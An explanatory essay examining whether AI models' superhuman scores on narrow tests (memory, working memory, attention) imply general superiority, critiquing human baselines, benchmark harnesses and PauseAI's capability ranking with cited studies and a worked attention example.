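# Superhuman narrow abilities in AI models, and whether they imply general superiority

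## What does it mean to say that an AI system is superhuman at something?

AI researchers call a system superhuman at a task when it does better than the best people under stated conditions. For a long time, the word was applied to games. A chess program beat the world champion in the 1990s, and Go programs overtook the best players in the 2010s. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have since beaten people on some tests of memory, attention, image recognition and language, abilities that people use in almost everything they do. Some writers infer that these systems now lack only general cognition, the capacity to learn, reason, plan and correct oneself in tasks one hasn't prepared for. They think a system that also had this capacity would be superior to people in every area and could take control from them.

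### The claim and its four steps

PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the building of more powerful AI, ranks AI abilities against those of humans in *State-of-the-art AI capabilities vs humans*. The "superhuman" group contains games, working memory, reading speed, thinking speed, amount of knowledge and efficiency of storage. "Better than most humans" includes language, reasoning, creativity, persuasion, programming and mathematics. "Worse than most humans" includes admitting ignorance, dexterous movement, planning, and continual learning (acquiring and keeping new knowledge after training has ended). PauseAI moves entries upward as systems improve, and expects that at some point "AI will outcompete every human in every metric imaginable" and that we will probably be dead soon after.

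PauseAI's page gives 16 September 2024 as its last update, so it describes models that are now several generations old. Its mathematics entry relies on a model that placed among the top 500 American students in an olympiad qualifier. Less than a year after that update, Google's Gemini Deep Think reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026). The entries also use different standards. The reasoning entry relies on a comparison with experts who hold PhDs, the creativity entry cites a test on which a model beat 99% of people, and the knowledge entry gives no score. The names of the abilities have changed too. In the March 2024 version, PauseAI credited Gemini 1.5 Pro with superhuman "learning speed" because it could get through a book in thirty seconds, but by September it listed the same feat under "reading speed".

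The other common form of the claim is a chart. Stanford HAI, the university institute that publishes the yearly AI Index, plots each year's best model as a percentage of the human baseline, which is the measured score of some group of people on the same benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule). On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, Stanford HAI gives 66.3% for the best model and 72.35% for people, which puts the model at about 92% on the chart. On some other benchmarks, including ones for image classification and language understanding, the best models have passed 100%. Russell Wald, the institute's executive director, drew a strong conclusion in a talk reported by Fortune (2025), saying that as of 2024 there were very few task categories in which people still surpassed AI.

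These categories are categories of test, and the AI Index warns that its chart covers only tasks with a clear structure for scoring. The chart also sets the human average at 100%, so a perfect model can reach only 111% where people average 90%, but 138% where they average 72%. A line's height above 100% therefore doesn't measure how superhuman a model is.

Set out in order, the argument that runs from such results to human disempowerment has four steps:

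1. Models exceed people on several basic abilities.
2. What they lack is general cognition.
3. Adding general cognition would give them general superiority: they would be better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks that matter.
4. General superiority would disempower people, who would lastingly lose the ability to decide what happens to them and their societies.

PauseAI asserts the first and last steps, and gets from one to the other by extrapolating the ranking. The middle steps are closer to what some researchers write. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. It uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and concludes that the first such system will already be superhuman on many tasks. That conclusion is weaker than step 3 because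 it covers many tasks rather than nearly all of them, and the paper uses a separate term, ASI, for systems that are superhuman across virtually every domain.

Each step can fail even if the one before it holds. A chess program satisfies only a narrow version of the first step.

### How a language model works

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model on an enormous body of text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the developers adjust the weights slightly to make the piece that came next more probable. Over trillions of pieces, the weights come to hold much of the grammar, fact and argument in the training data. A second phase trains the model on examples of good answers and on problems whose solutions a program can check, strengthening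 whatever produced the successful attempts.

After training, the weights stay fixed in ordinary use. The model generates text one piece at a time, adding each piece to what is already there. At each step, everything it can take into account is in its context window: the user's question, any documents or images, and its own earlier output. Information can therefore reach an answer either through the weights, which were set during training, or through the context window, which starts empty in each new session unless software refills it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, states that many current systems learn only during training or within the context, and that a robust system would have to keep what it learns.

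A model's input also differs from a person's. Software cuts text into short chunks of characters, called tokens, and turns each token into a list of numbers. People take in text through their eyes, fingertips or ears. Burnell and colleagues call the model's way of reading easier in one respect, because the model doesn't have to pick letters out of a picture, but also lossy, and they cite models' trouble with spelling as a symptom. Vision-language models take images too. Typically, another network converts patches of the image into lists of numbers, which the model processes along with the text.

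People rarely test a model alone. They usually test it with a harness, the software that supplies instructions, stores notes and connects the model to tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code. The harness can greatly affect the score. On the public tasks of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% after two changes to the settings. One change let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other condensed long histories to fit in the context window. The model's weights were the same in both cases. Burnell and colleagues still recommend testing the whole system, because that is what people will use, but they concede that this is like concluding that a person has become more intelligent after being handed a calculator.

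### What a comparison with people depends on

Whether a system counts as superhuman depends most on which people it is compared with. A widely used scale, the Levels of AGI that Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, grades systems by the share of people they outperform. In the version reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), a "competent" system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The top two grades are easy to confuse. That paper lists AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, as a virtuoso, whereas *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) cites the same scale and calls AlphaGo superhuman at Go but not competent at anything else.

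The choice of comparison group can move the date of "surpassing people" by years. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, which analyzes only technical and scientific benchmarks, finds that frontier models passed average people in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025. It projects that they will match top performers around October 2027, but warns that the human data are sparse. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. That is a sensible reference point for generality, but beating the sample's median member only shows that a system is better than average.

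The number of people tested matters almost as much, especially for claims about the best human performance. *H-ARC* (2024) gave visual puzzles from an earlier ARC test to people recruited online, about ten per puzzle, and at least one person solved 98.8% of the puzzles. According to the paper, that figure would probably rise with a thousand people per puzzle. The best score in a small sample therefore understates what people can do, and Burnell and colleagues add that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. Pooling results across people, however, can overstate what one person can do. Two to ten members of the public tried each puzzle in the next version, ARC-AGI-2, and at least two of them solved it, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). This is the basis for the claim that humans solve 100%. But when 407 people made 13,405 attempts on a larger pool of candidate items, only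 62% of the attempts succeeded, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports.

At the other extreme, a well-known claim of better-than-human image classification rested on a single annotator, as Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) found when they examined comparisons cited by the AI Index in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*. They also found that some of the source papers for the human baselines in a standard set of language tasks did not report how many people took part or how the researchers had recruited them.

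A comparison with people also depends on the conditions they worked under, including how much time they had, whether they were trying and whether they could look things up. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, cites a study in which raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers to medical questions good or very good, but only 22% of physicians' answers. The physicians' answers came from a Reddit forum, so they were unlikely to be their best work. The ARC-AGI-2 testers, by contrast, earned $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each correct task, and spent a median of 2.3 minutes on an attempt. Tools also matter, since a person with a search engine or an AI model is a stronger opponent than the same person without one. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developers should report the number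 of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had and how their test differed from the model's.

Such differences are easy to miss. *CogArena* (2026), which puts AI agents through psychology experiments, takes its human baselines from earlier studies instead of testing people on its own version of the tasks. According to its appendix, its pictures for visual recognition are probably easier than the original photographs. People would likely beat the baseline on these pictures, so the agents' scores on that task look better than they should.

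Contamination can also inflate a model's score. It occurs when test questions or their answers were in the training data, so that the model may reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. In 2025, critics said Meta might have trained its Llama 4 model on test material, which Meta disputed. Outsiders can seldom settle such questions because they cannot inspect the training data. The usual protection is to keep the test unpublished, but many good benchmarks are fully public, as Burnell and colleagues complain.

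People also bring prior experience to a test, and Cowley and colleagues tried to remove its effect. They showed 134 people computer-generated nonsense objects that nobody could have seen before, with five example pictures for each of five classes and one for a sixth, and then asked them to sort new objects. An image-recognition network did the same task. On hard trials with the five-example classes, the network was right 79.6% of the time and people 71.9%. On the class with one example, the network's accuracy fell to 36.7%, while people's stayed at 70.4%. If the researchers had tested only the first kind of trial, the network would have appeared better than people at sorting objects.

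### Performance and competence

A fair score still has to be interpreted. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology. Competence is what a system knows or has the inner capacity to do, and performance is what it does when tested. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats unsupported. This suggests that they do know, and that they drop their toys because their hands are clumsy.

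Firestone draws three rules from this for "species-fair" comparisons. The first is to give machines human limits. Alterations too small for people to notice can make an image classifier mistake a photograph of a cat for a dog. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of the classifier, the alterations that still fooled it also fooled people, at least when they saw the images briefly. The second rule is to give people the machine's limits. When people had to label patterns of visual noise using only the labels available to the machine, they agreed with its odd choices more often than chance would predict. The third is to align the task, even if that means using different materials for each side. Human recognition drops suddenly when a cropped image gets too small. Machine recognition had seemed to decline gradually, but it showed the same sudden drop when researchers used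 the machine's responses to determine the crops.

Firestone accepts that some failures reflect a real lack of ability, including the failure of 2010s image networks to learn to tell whether two shapes were the same or different. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network still did no better than chance after a million. This result does not show whether the models that have replaced those networks have the same limitation.

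Victories need the same scrutiny. Programs that beat the best video game players could often see the whole map and react faster than any human, so part of their lead may have had little to do with strategy. A high score on a test whose questions were in the model's training data is a clearer case of performance without competence. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner (2019) uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the opposite error of scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do, such as by dismissing a model for a mistake that most people also make.

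### One score against two baselines

Whether a model counts as superhuman can depend on the human baseline used, as ARC-AGI-3 shows. The benchmark scores players on how efficiently they use their actions, relative to a human baseline set at 100%. OpenAI estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, states that Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, scored 62.7% with the standard harness. That is well short of the official human baseline, but if the average tester's score were set at 100%, Astra would score about 131% and could be called superhuman. "Better than average" is the accurate description, though even that is approximate, because the 48% is OpenAI's own estimate for the public tasks and Astra's score comes from a different set that ARC Prize does not publish.

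With a second harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long sessions, Astra scored 99.9%, level with the official baseline. Many news reports compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage did the same, and gives the like-for-like comparison as 62.7% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol.

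## Do models remember more than people do?

Memory in a language model can mean the knowledge in its weights, the text in its context window, or the lasting storage of new experience, as when people remember what a colleague told them last month. A model on its own lacks the third kind. Models may therefore be far ahead of people in one kind of memory and far behind in another, as PauseAI's ranking implies.

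### Knowledge in the weights

Researchers measure storage in bits. Miller (1956) defines one bit as the information needed to decide between two equally likely alternatives, such as whether a man is taller or shorter than six feet when the chances are 50-50.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how many bits a model can hold by training small models on random strings. Such strings contain no grammar or facts to generalize from, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it held 64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits. After training, the researchers calculated how many fewer bits it took to write down the strings using the model's predictions, and counted that saving as the amount memorized. The saving grew with the number of strings, then levelled off. For a model with 6.86 million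 parameters (individual weights), the limit was about 25 million bits, or some 36,000 strings. Across models, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter.

Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated that people remember around a billion bits. He analyzed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, and were tested minutes or days later. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, explains that the tests often used true/false or multiple-choice questions, so that even a vague memory counted, and that experimenters often tested a group that had not seen the material to measure how much people could guess. People retained close to two bits per second whatever the material, which adds up to somewhat more than a billion bits, or a few hundred megabytes, over a lifetime. Merkle considers the estimate accurate only to within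 an order of magnitude.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model would need roughly 280 million parameters to match Landauer's figure for a human lifetime. A model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, could hold 28.8 billion bits, about 29 times that figure. PauseAI puts GPT-4 at 1.7 trillion parameters, which OpenAI has never confirmed. At that size, it could hold 6.1 trillion bits, about 6,000 times the human figure, which fits PauseAI's statement that GPT-4 knows "thousands of times more" than people do.

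The 3.6-bit figure is uncertain, especially for large models. The biggest models in the random-string experiment had 20 million parameters, so applying the result to 8 billion means extrapolating by a factor of 400. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter from earlier work, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds only 0.78 when models memorize random labels instead of random strings. Even at 0.78 bits, the 8-billion-parameter model would hold about six times Landauer's estimate.

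A more serious problem is that the two numbers measure different things, and the choice of measure decides which side comes out ahead. Morris and colleagues measured the most a model can hold when filled with noise. Landauer estimated how much people have actually retained, and nobody knows how much more they could hold. Comparing maximums would require an estimate of the brain's raw capacity. Estimates based on the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, start at about 10 trillion bits, more than the 6.1 trillion for GPT-4. Merkle distrusts such estimates because the brain is highly redundant and some synapses may not contribute to memory.

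PauseAI's "storage efficiency" entry has the same weakness. PauseAI argues that GPT-4 is more efficient because it stores more knowledge than people do and has a hundredth or a thousandth as many connections. Landauer speculated that people can retrieve facts flexibly and creatively because they have much more hardware than their stored knowledge requires. If he is right, human memory is good partly because its storage efficiency is low.

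Estimates of what people know about language provide another check on the units. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, calculate that an adult speaker has learned about 12.5 million bits about English, nearly all of it word meanings. They count 40,000 words and idioms, place each meaning in a space of 300 dimensions, and allow one bit per dimension. If a bit in their estimate were the same as a bit in a model's weights, 3.5 million parameters could hold an adult's knowledge of English. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 35 times as many parameters but writes much worse than an adult. Mollica and Piantadosi count the bits needed to specify what a person has learned, however the brain stores it, while a model's weights must also contain a working mechanism for using the language.

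The comparison also leaves out how much material models and people needed. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. If its capacity is 28.8 billion bits, it kept at most 0.002 bits per token on average. A person who reads four words a second and retains two bits a second keeps about half a bit per word. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because much of a model's training text is repetitive, but models store so much knowledge because they train on an enormous amount of text, not because they retain much of it.

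People need far less repetition, at least for pictures. In *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details* (2008), Brady, Konkle and colleagues showed 14 people pictures of 2,500 objects for three seconds each, over five and a half hours. They then showed them pairs of pictures and asked which of the two they had seen before. Participants chose correctly 92% of the time when the other picture showed a different kind of object, 88% when it showed another object of the same kind, and 87% when it showed the same object in a different state or pose. Participants did not know which objects would be tested or what the alternatives would be, so they could not have prepared by memorizing a particular detail.

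Brady and colleagues convert these results into 17.8 bits per picture, but that number can't be compared with models' capacity either, because it is only the length of the label needed to tell each remembered picture from the others. It would be the same for coloured letters as for detailed scenes. Recognizing a picture is also easier than describing it from memory, and *Keeping it real*, a review of research on visual cognition, notes that other ways of testing retrieval have suggested a smaller capacity. Even so, people could recognize pictures they had seen only once, for three seconds. By contrast, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data to memorize all the facts in Wikidata, a public database.

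Models are superhuman in how many written facts they can recall, whatever the bit counts are. No one can answer questions on as wide a range of subjects as a large model can, from contract law to Finnish grammar, protein chemistry and thousands of others. But a person's memory also contains faces, routes, conversations and physical skills that nobody has written down. Landauer's estimate leaves out some of this too, such as how to ride a bicycle.

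### Hallucination as failed recall

How reliably a model can retrieve its knowledge is a separate question. Researchers test this with closed-book questions, which the model must answer from its weights without consulting documents. The model always assigns some answer a higher probability than the rest, whether the fact appeared ten thousand times in the training data or never. When the weights encode the fact only weakly, the model often produces a fluent sentence with the wrong name or date. In this kind of error, called a hallucination, the model fails both to retrieve the fact and to signal that it hasn't.

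Larger models recall facts better. PauseAI notes that they hallucinate far less than smaller ones, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* uses the link between size and factual knowledge to estimate the size of models whose developers do not disclose it. Admitting ignorance is a different skill, and PauseAI ranks models below most humans at it. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. If one guesses wrongly on the remaining 40 and the other declines to answer them, both have an accuracy of 60%, but the first has made 40 false statements. A useful closed-book test therefore counts wrong answers and refusals separately.

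Memory contests between people and models usually don't measure whether contestants can tell when they don't know something, because the scoring gives credit for correct answers and rarely deducts points for confident errors. A person who knows a tenth as much as a model but can tell when they don't know may be the better source for a decision that depends on one fact.

### What a model can find in its context window

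In a needle-in-a-haystack test, researchers hide a sentence in a very long text and ask a question that only this sentence answers. They vary the text's length and the sentence's position to see when the model misses it. In its "working memory" entry, PauseAI uses a result of this kind to compare the 7 or so items that an average person can remember with the "99% of 7 million words" it credits Gemini 1.5 Pro with remembering. The 99% is the share of hidden sentences that the model found. The test did not require it to reproduce the 7 million words or answer questions that depended on most of them.

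The basic version of the test is easy because the hidden sentence has nothing to do with the text around it and usually shares words with the question. A word processor's search function could often find it. Later benchmarks make the task harder:

- NoLiMa avoids shared words. The text might mention that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might ask which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden.
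- RULER hides several sentences at once, and adds tasks such as following a chain of variables or finding the most frequent words in the text.
- MRCR uses a long conversation with several nearly identical requests, for instance for poems about the same animal. The model has to reproduce the answer to one particular request.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, object that tests such as MRCR raise the difficulty mainly by making the text longer, which confuses the problem of finding the right passage with that of telling it apart from similar ones. The distinction matters when the size of the context window is used as a measure of memory. *Learning to Forget* (2026) summarizes evidence that models miss information well within their context window, and that their performance declines with both distance and the amount of competing information.

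Models are superhuman at searching a text for a distinctive passage, which they can do much faster than any person can read the text. However, a model with a large context window may not be able to use everything in it.

### Seven items and seven million words

The seven items in PauseAI's comparison come from a different kind of test, the digit-span test, in which people see or hear a series of digits and repeat it from memory. The series gets longer until they fail. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave this test and nine other memory tasks to 50 people recruited online and to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. People managed 6.88 digits on average. All the models repeated series of up to 20 digits without error and were nearly perfect on the other tasks, which included retelling a story and finding routes on a memorized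 map.

The people saw the digits one at a time and could not look back, while the models still had the digits in their context window when they answered. This is like letting a person copy the digits from a sheet of paper, and most adults could copy 20 without error. A score of 20 isn't superhuman even on the human version of the test, since people who have trained with mnemonic techniques can recall much longer lists. The 50 participants were also paid a flat $20 for up to an hour's work, so they had little reason to try especially hard.

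Wang and colleagues also gave the models a human limit, as Firestone recommends. Psychologists often estimate that working memory holds about four chunks, each of which can be a compressed idea. The researchers therefore built a version of each model that could save only four notes while it had access to the material, and then had to answer from the notes alone. These versions' scores were much closer to people's. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the digit-span scores of one small model, Qwen3-8B, moved 0.61 closer to the human ones. Telling the models to imitate a person with limited memory had little effect on most tasks, and telling them to act like a participant in an experiment had no effect on digit span. Much of the models' advantage therefore depended on having the original text available. Although the four-note limit brought the models' scores closer to people's, the restricted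 models did not always forget the same things as people.

### Working memory

In psychology, working memory means holding a small amount of information and changing it while using it. Repeating digits mostly tests the holding. In the n-back task, people also have to update what they hold. They see letters one at a time and say whether each matches the one *n* places earlier. In the 2-back version, the last letter of T, R, T is a match, but the last letter of R, K, T, R is not, because the earlier R is three places back. Near-matches like this, called lures, are familiar enough to tempt people into answering "match".

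The nine models that Wang and colleagues tested were nearly perfect with *n* from 1 to 3. Weaker models make mistakes, and *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) looks for the cause in 15 open models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Sharpening the focus of the relevant attention heads, the components that fetch information from earlier positions in the text, barely helped. But the non-target letters were interfering with the target, and removing their identity improved the models' ability to tell matches from non-matches in 42 of 43 cases.

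Wang and Sun found the same kind of problem on a much larger scale. They adapted a psychological experiment on proactive interference, in which something learned earlier disrupts the recall of something newer. The model reads a stream of entries such as "visual art: Braque", "tools: plunger" and "visual art: Pollock". Each of the 46 categories receives between 3 and 400 values, mixed in with updates to the others. The model must then give the latest value in every category. It is told this task at the start, and every earlier value is irrelevant.

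Each doubling of the number of updates lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points, though accuracy fell more slowly in larger models. With 400 updates per category, all but one of the medium-sized models scored 0%. With a moderate number of updates, most errors were earlier values from the right category. Instructions to forget or ignore the earlier entries made little difference.

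Longer text alone could not explain the decline. In one experiment, Wang and Sun kept the stream the same length and varied only how many of the 46 categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it had to report two, but its accuracy dropped below 5% when it had to report all 46. Lengthening each value from one word to ten words joined together also reduced every model's accuracy to below 40%, with only 20 updates per category.

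Chattaraj and Raj (2026) confirmed the effect in newer models in a larger study, *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*. They asked for either the first or the latest value in each category, and obtained complete results from 39 models. Average accuracy on the latest value fell from 94% with 3 values per category to 3% with 300. Accuracy on the first value was still 96% with 50 values, but fell to 25% with 300. All 39 models recalled first values better than latest ones. People usually show the opposite pattern in comparable experiments, because new material tends to displace old, although the result depends on the design.

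The models differed greatly, however. Chattaraj and Raj combined each model's results into a score with a maximum of about 188. OpenAI's o1, a model that works through a problem in text before answering, scored 186.4 for first values and only 22.0 for latest ones. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178.4 and 170.3. The latter is about 91% of the maximum, so interference had little effect on it. Wang and Sun had called limited resistance to interference an inherent property of transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. The result for Claude Opus 4.5 suggests that developers can largely overcome the limit, at least at these loads. That model dates from late 2025, so the averages for all 39 models are a poor guide to the best models of 2026. The studies also disagree about model size. Wang and Sun found that larger models resisted proactive interference better, but in Chattaraj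 and Raj's later and more varied sample, size explained only 6% of the differences. The length of the context window did not predict resistance to interference in either study.

These errors are unlike ordinary forgetting because the old and new statements both remain fully visible to the model, as *When Context Changes* (2026), another study of how models handle updated information, points out. *Learning to Forget* attributes the problem to the standard attention mechanism, in which every earlier entry takes part in every computation and nothing selectively suppresses the outdated ones. Chattaraj and Raj found that when a model got the latest value wrong, it had almost always mixed up values it had seen, and only 0.2% of the errors were invented values. Wang and Sun reported more invented values at the highest loads.

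How people compare is harder to establish. Wang and Sun cite psychological research in which people's recall got worse at first but then levelled off, and they suggest that people detach outdated associations before storing new ones. But a person with a digit span of seven could not keep 46 changing values in mind, and would fail the full task if the entries disappeared after being read. With a printed log, the same person could start from the bottom and find the latest value in every category. This second condition is closer to the model's situation, and a careful person in it should beat most of the models that Chattaraj and Raj tested.

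PauseAI's working-memory entry is therefore wrong as it stands. Models have exact access to vastly more text than people can hold in mind, and the best ones handle n-back tasks and moderate numbers of updates almost perfectly. But many models have performed poorly at tracking which of many similar items is current, even when the text they were given contained the answer.

### Keeping what is new

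Developers could keep adjusting a model's weights while people use it, but this carries risks. Training a network on something new can erode what it learned earlier, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Many users also share one set of weights, so details learned from one person's documents could turn up in another person's answers. In ordinary use, then, the weights stay fixed, whereas people add about two bits a second to their long-term memory, by Landauer's estimate.

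Developers compensate with external memory. In the simplest version, the harness lets the model write notes to a file and loads the file into the context window at the start of the next session. When the notes no longer fit, a retrieval system searches them and loads only those that seem relevant. Unlike human memory, such a store can be exact and almost unlimited. But the model has to choose what to write down before anyone asks for it, and the system has to find the right note months later.

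The experiment with four notes suggests how much this first decision matters. When the models answered factual questions about a Wikipedia passage from their notes alone, the small Llama 3 8B moved 0.29 closer to human scores on the similarity scale. Claude Opus 4.6 did not move, which suggests its four notes kept what the questions required. Good note-taking can evidently make up for a very small memory, but the experiment covered only one short passage and a few minutes, and an assistant that works with someone for a year has to choose from far more material.

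LongMemEval, a benchmark for chat assistants, covers more of the problem. Its questions are about details scattered over many past conversations, including facts that the user later changed and facts that the user never mentioned. The changed facts can again cause interference. If someone has moved house, a search may return both the old and new addresses, and the model has to pick the current one. Here, an external store has an advantage over the context window because the model can overwrite or delete notes, as it could in the four-note system of Wang and colleagues. When the user never mentioned a fact, the assistant should say that it doesn't know, which takes the same skill as in a closed-book test.

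Notes can't replace everything that people gain from experience. Someone who has done a job for a month works faster and makes fewer mistakes without consulting a record of what happened. A model with a month of notes has to reread the relevant ones in every session, and they take up space in its context window. Some researchers are building models with some parameters that can change during use, which would come closer to human learning. For now, a model with a well-kept archive can store more new information than any person can memorize, but a person can keep an archive too.

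## Do models pay attention better than people do?

A model that reports an outdated value while the current one is in its context window has used the wrong piece of information, even though the right one was still available. Psychologists would call this a failure of attention at least as much as of memory.

Burnell and colleagues define attention as the ability to focus cognitive resources on particular perceptions, thoughts or task demands. Capacity is how much a system can focus on at once. Selective attention means focusing on what matters for the current goal, which includes ignoring distractions, keeping the focus over time and shifting it deliberately. A further ability is letting something unexpected, such as the smell of smoke, interrupt that focus, so that danger is noticed, but not so easily that nothing gets done.

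Engineers also use the word "attention" for a calculation inside transformers, but the shared name doesn't mean that transformers are good at paying attention.

### How transformer attention works

Vaswani and colleagues gave the calculation its standard form in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017):

softmax(QKᵀ / √d)V

A transformer multiplies each token's list of numbers by three sets of learned weights to get three new lists, called the query, the key and the value. Roughly, the query represents the information to look for in other tokens, the key represents the kind of information this token contains, and the value represents the content passed on to other tokens. Q, K and V are tables of all the tokens' queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key.

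In this example, the network is updating its numbers for "she" in the tokens "Ann", "waved" and "she". The query for "she" is (1, 1, 1, 1), so d is 4 and √d is 2. These values are illustrative, and real keys are much longer.

| Token | Key | Query × key | Divided by √d | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (10, 0) |
| waved | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (0, 10) |
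| she | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (2, 2) |

To get each score, the network multiplies the query and the key entry by entry, adds up the results, and divides by √d. It divides because longer keys tend to produce larger scores, which would put almost all the weight on one token. Without the division, "Ann" would get 87% of the weight here. The softmax step raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, 11.11, so that the weights are positive and add up to 1. The network then multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results: 0.665 × (10, 0) + 0.090 × (0, 10) + 0.245 × (2, 2) ≈ (7.1, 1.4). Most of the new content for "she" comes from "Ann", which is how a pronoun can pick up information about the person it refers to.

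A model's attention heads run many such calculations side by side, layer after layer. Heads specialize, so *Counting on Thinking* (2026), a study of how models integrate evidence, analyzes only the few that put the most weight on the letters in its task. It also measures how widely a head spreads its weights, from 0 if one token gets everything to 1 if all tokens get the same. The weights in the table score 0.76. A head that put all its weight on "waved" would score 0, the most focused score possible, but would contribute nothing about who "she" is.

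Softmax also never gives a token zero weight, so irrelevant text always gets some of the weight. Suppose one relevant token scores 5 points higher than every other token. Among 100 others, it gets 60% of the weight, but among 100,000 it gets 0.15%. A lead of 15 points would raise that to 97%. A model can therefore be selective even in very long texts, but only if it has learned in training to give the relevant tokens a large enough lead.

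Training can also teach a model to favour the wrong parts of its input. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) followed seven models while they trained on records of agents carrying out tasks. Every input contained the complete task description, but over 800 training updates the attention weight on it generally declined, while the weight on the agent's latest observation rose. The paper suggests that training favours whatever makes the next action predictable, and the latest observation is often enough to predict it without the goal. A low weight doesn't prove that a model is ignoring the description, since information from it can also travel through other tokens in earlier layers.

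### The case for machine attention

People are bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to spend two hours watching a pointer move around a dial in equal steps and to report the occasional double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

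People also overlook things they aren't looking for, an effect called inattentional blindness. In *Gorillas in Our Midst* (1999), Simons and Chabris asked viewers to count the passes between basketball players in a video, and about half failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the game. Expertise does little to prevent this. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe inserted a picture of a gorilla into lung scans that 24 radiologists were searching for nodules. Twenty of the radiologists missed the gorilla, although it was 48 times the size of a typical nodule.

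Human capacity is small too. In a kind of experiment that Pylyshyn and Storm introduced in 1988, people track several moving dots among others that look the same. They can usually track about four, though Alvarez and Franconeri showed in 2007 that people can track up to eight if the dots move slowly enough.

Software doesn't get tired, and an operator can give a model an empty context window for each new item. In a document of 100,000 tokens, each standard attention head computes weights for about five billion pairs of tokens, so a clause near the beginning can interact directly with one near the end that contradicts it. An operator can also run a copy for each of a thousand camera feeds, a job that would otherwise take a thousand guards working in shifts.

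These advantages are real, but some have little to do with intelligence. A few lines of code that measured each movement of Mackworth's pointer would catch every double step. Parallel copies of a model can cover many scans at once, but they share the same weights, so what one copy overlooks, the others will probably overlook too. A thousand copies checking the same scan are therefore worth much less than a thousand independent opinions.

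### Position and length

Whether a model uses a piece of information can depend on where it appears in the text. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and 20 passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo was right about 76% of the time when the passage came first, 63% when it came last and 54% when it was tenth. With no passages at all, the model was right 56% of the time, so having the answer in the tenth passage didn't help.

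People recalling a list of words also do best with the beginning and the end, but they can no longer see the list.

The simple position effect has weakened since GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is long obsolete. In *Context Rot* (2025), Hong, Troynikov and Huber of Chroma, a database company, tested 18 models from the GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 generation. In a needle-in-a-haystack test with 11 positions, the position of the hidden sentence made no notable difference. Accuracy still fell as the text grew, and it fell faster when the question and the hidden sentence were less similar in meaning. Adding a sentence that resembled the answer but was wrong lowered accuracy further, and adding four lowered it more than adding one.

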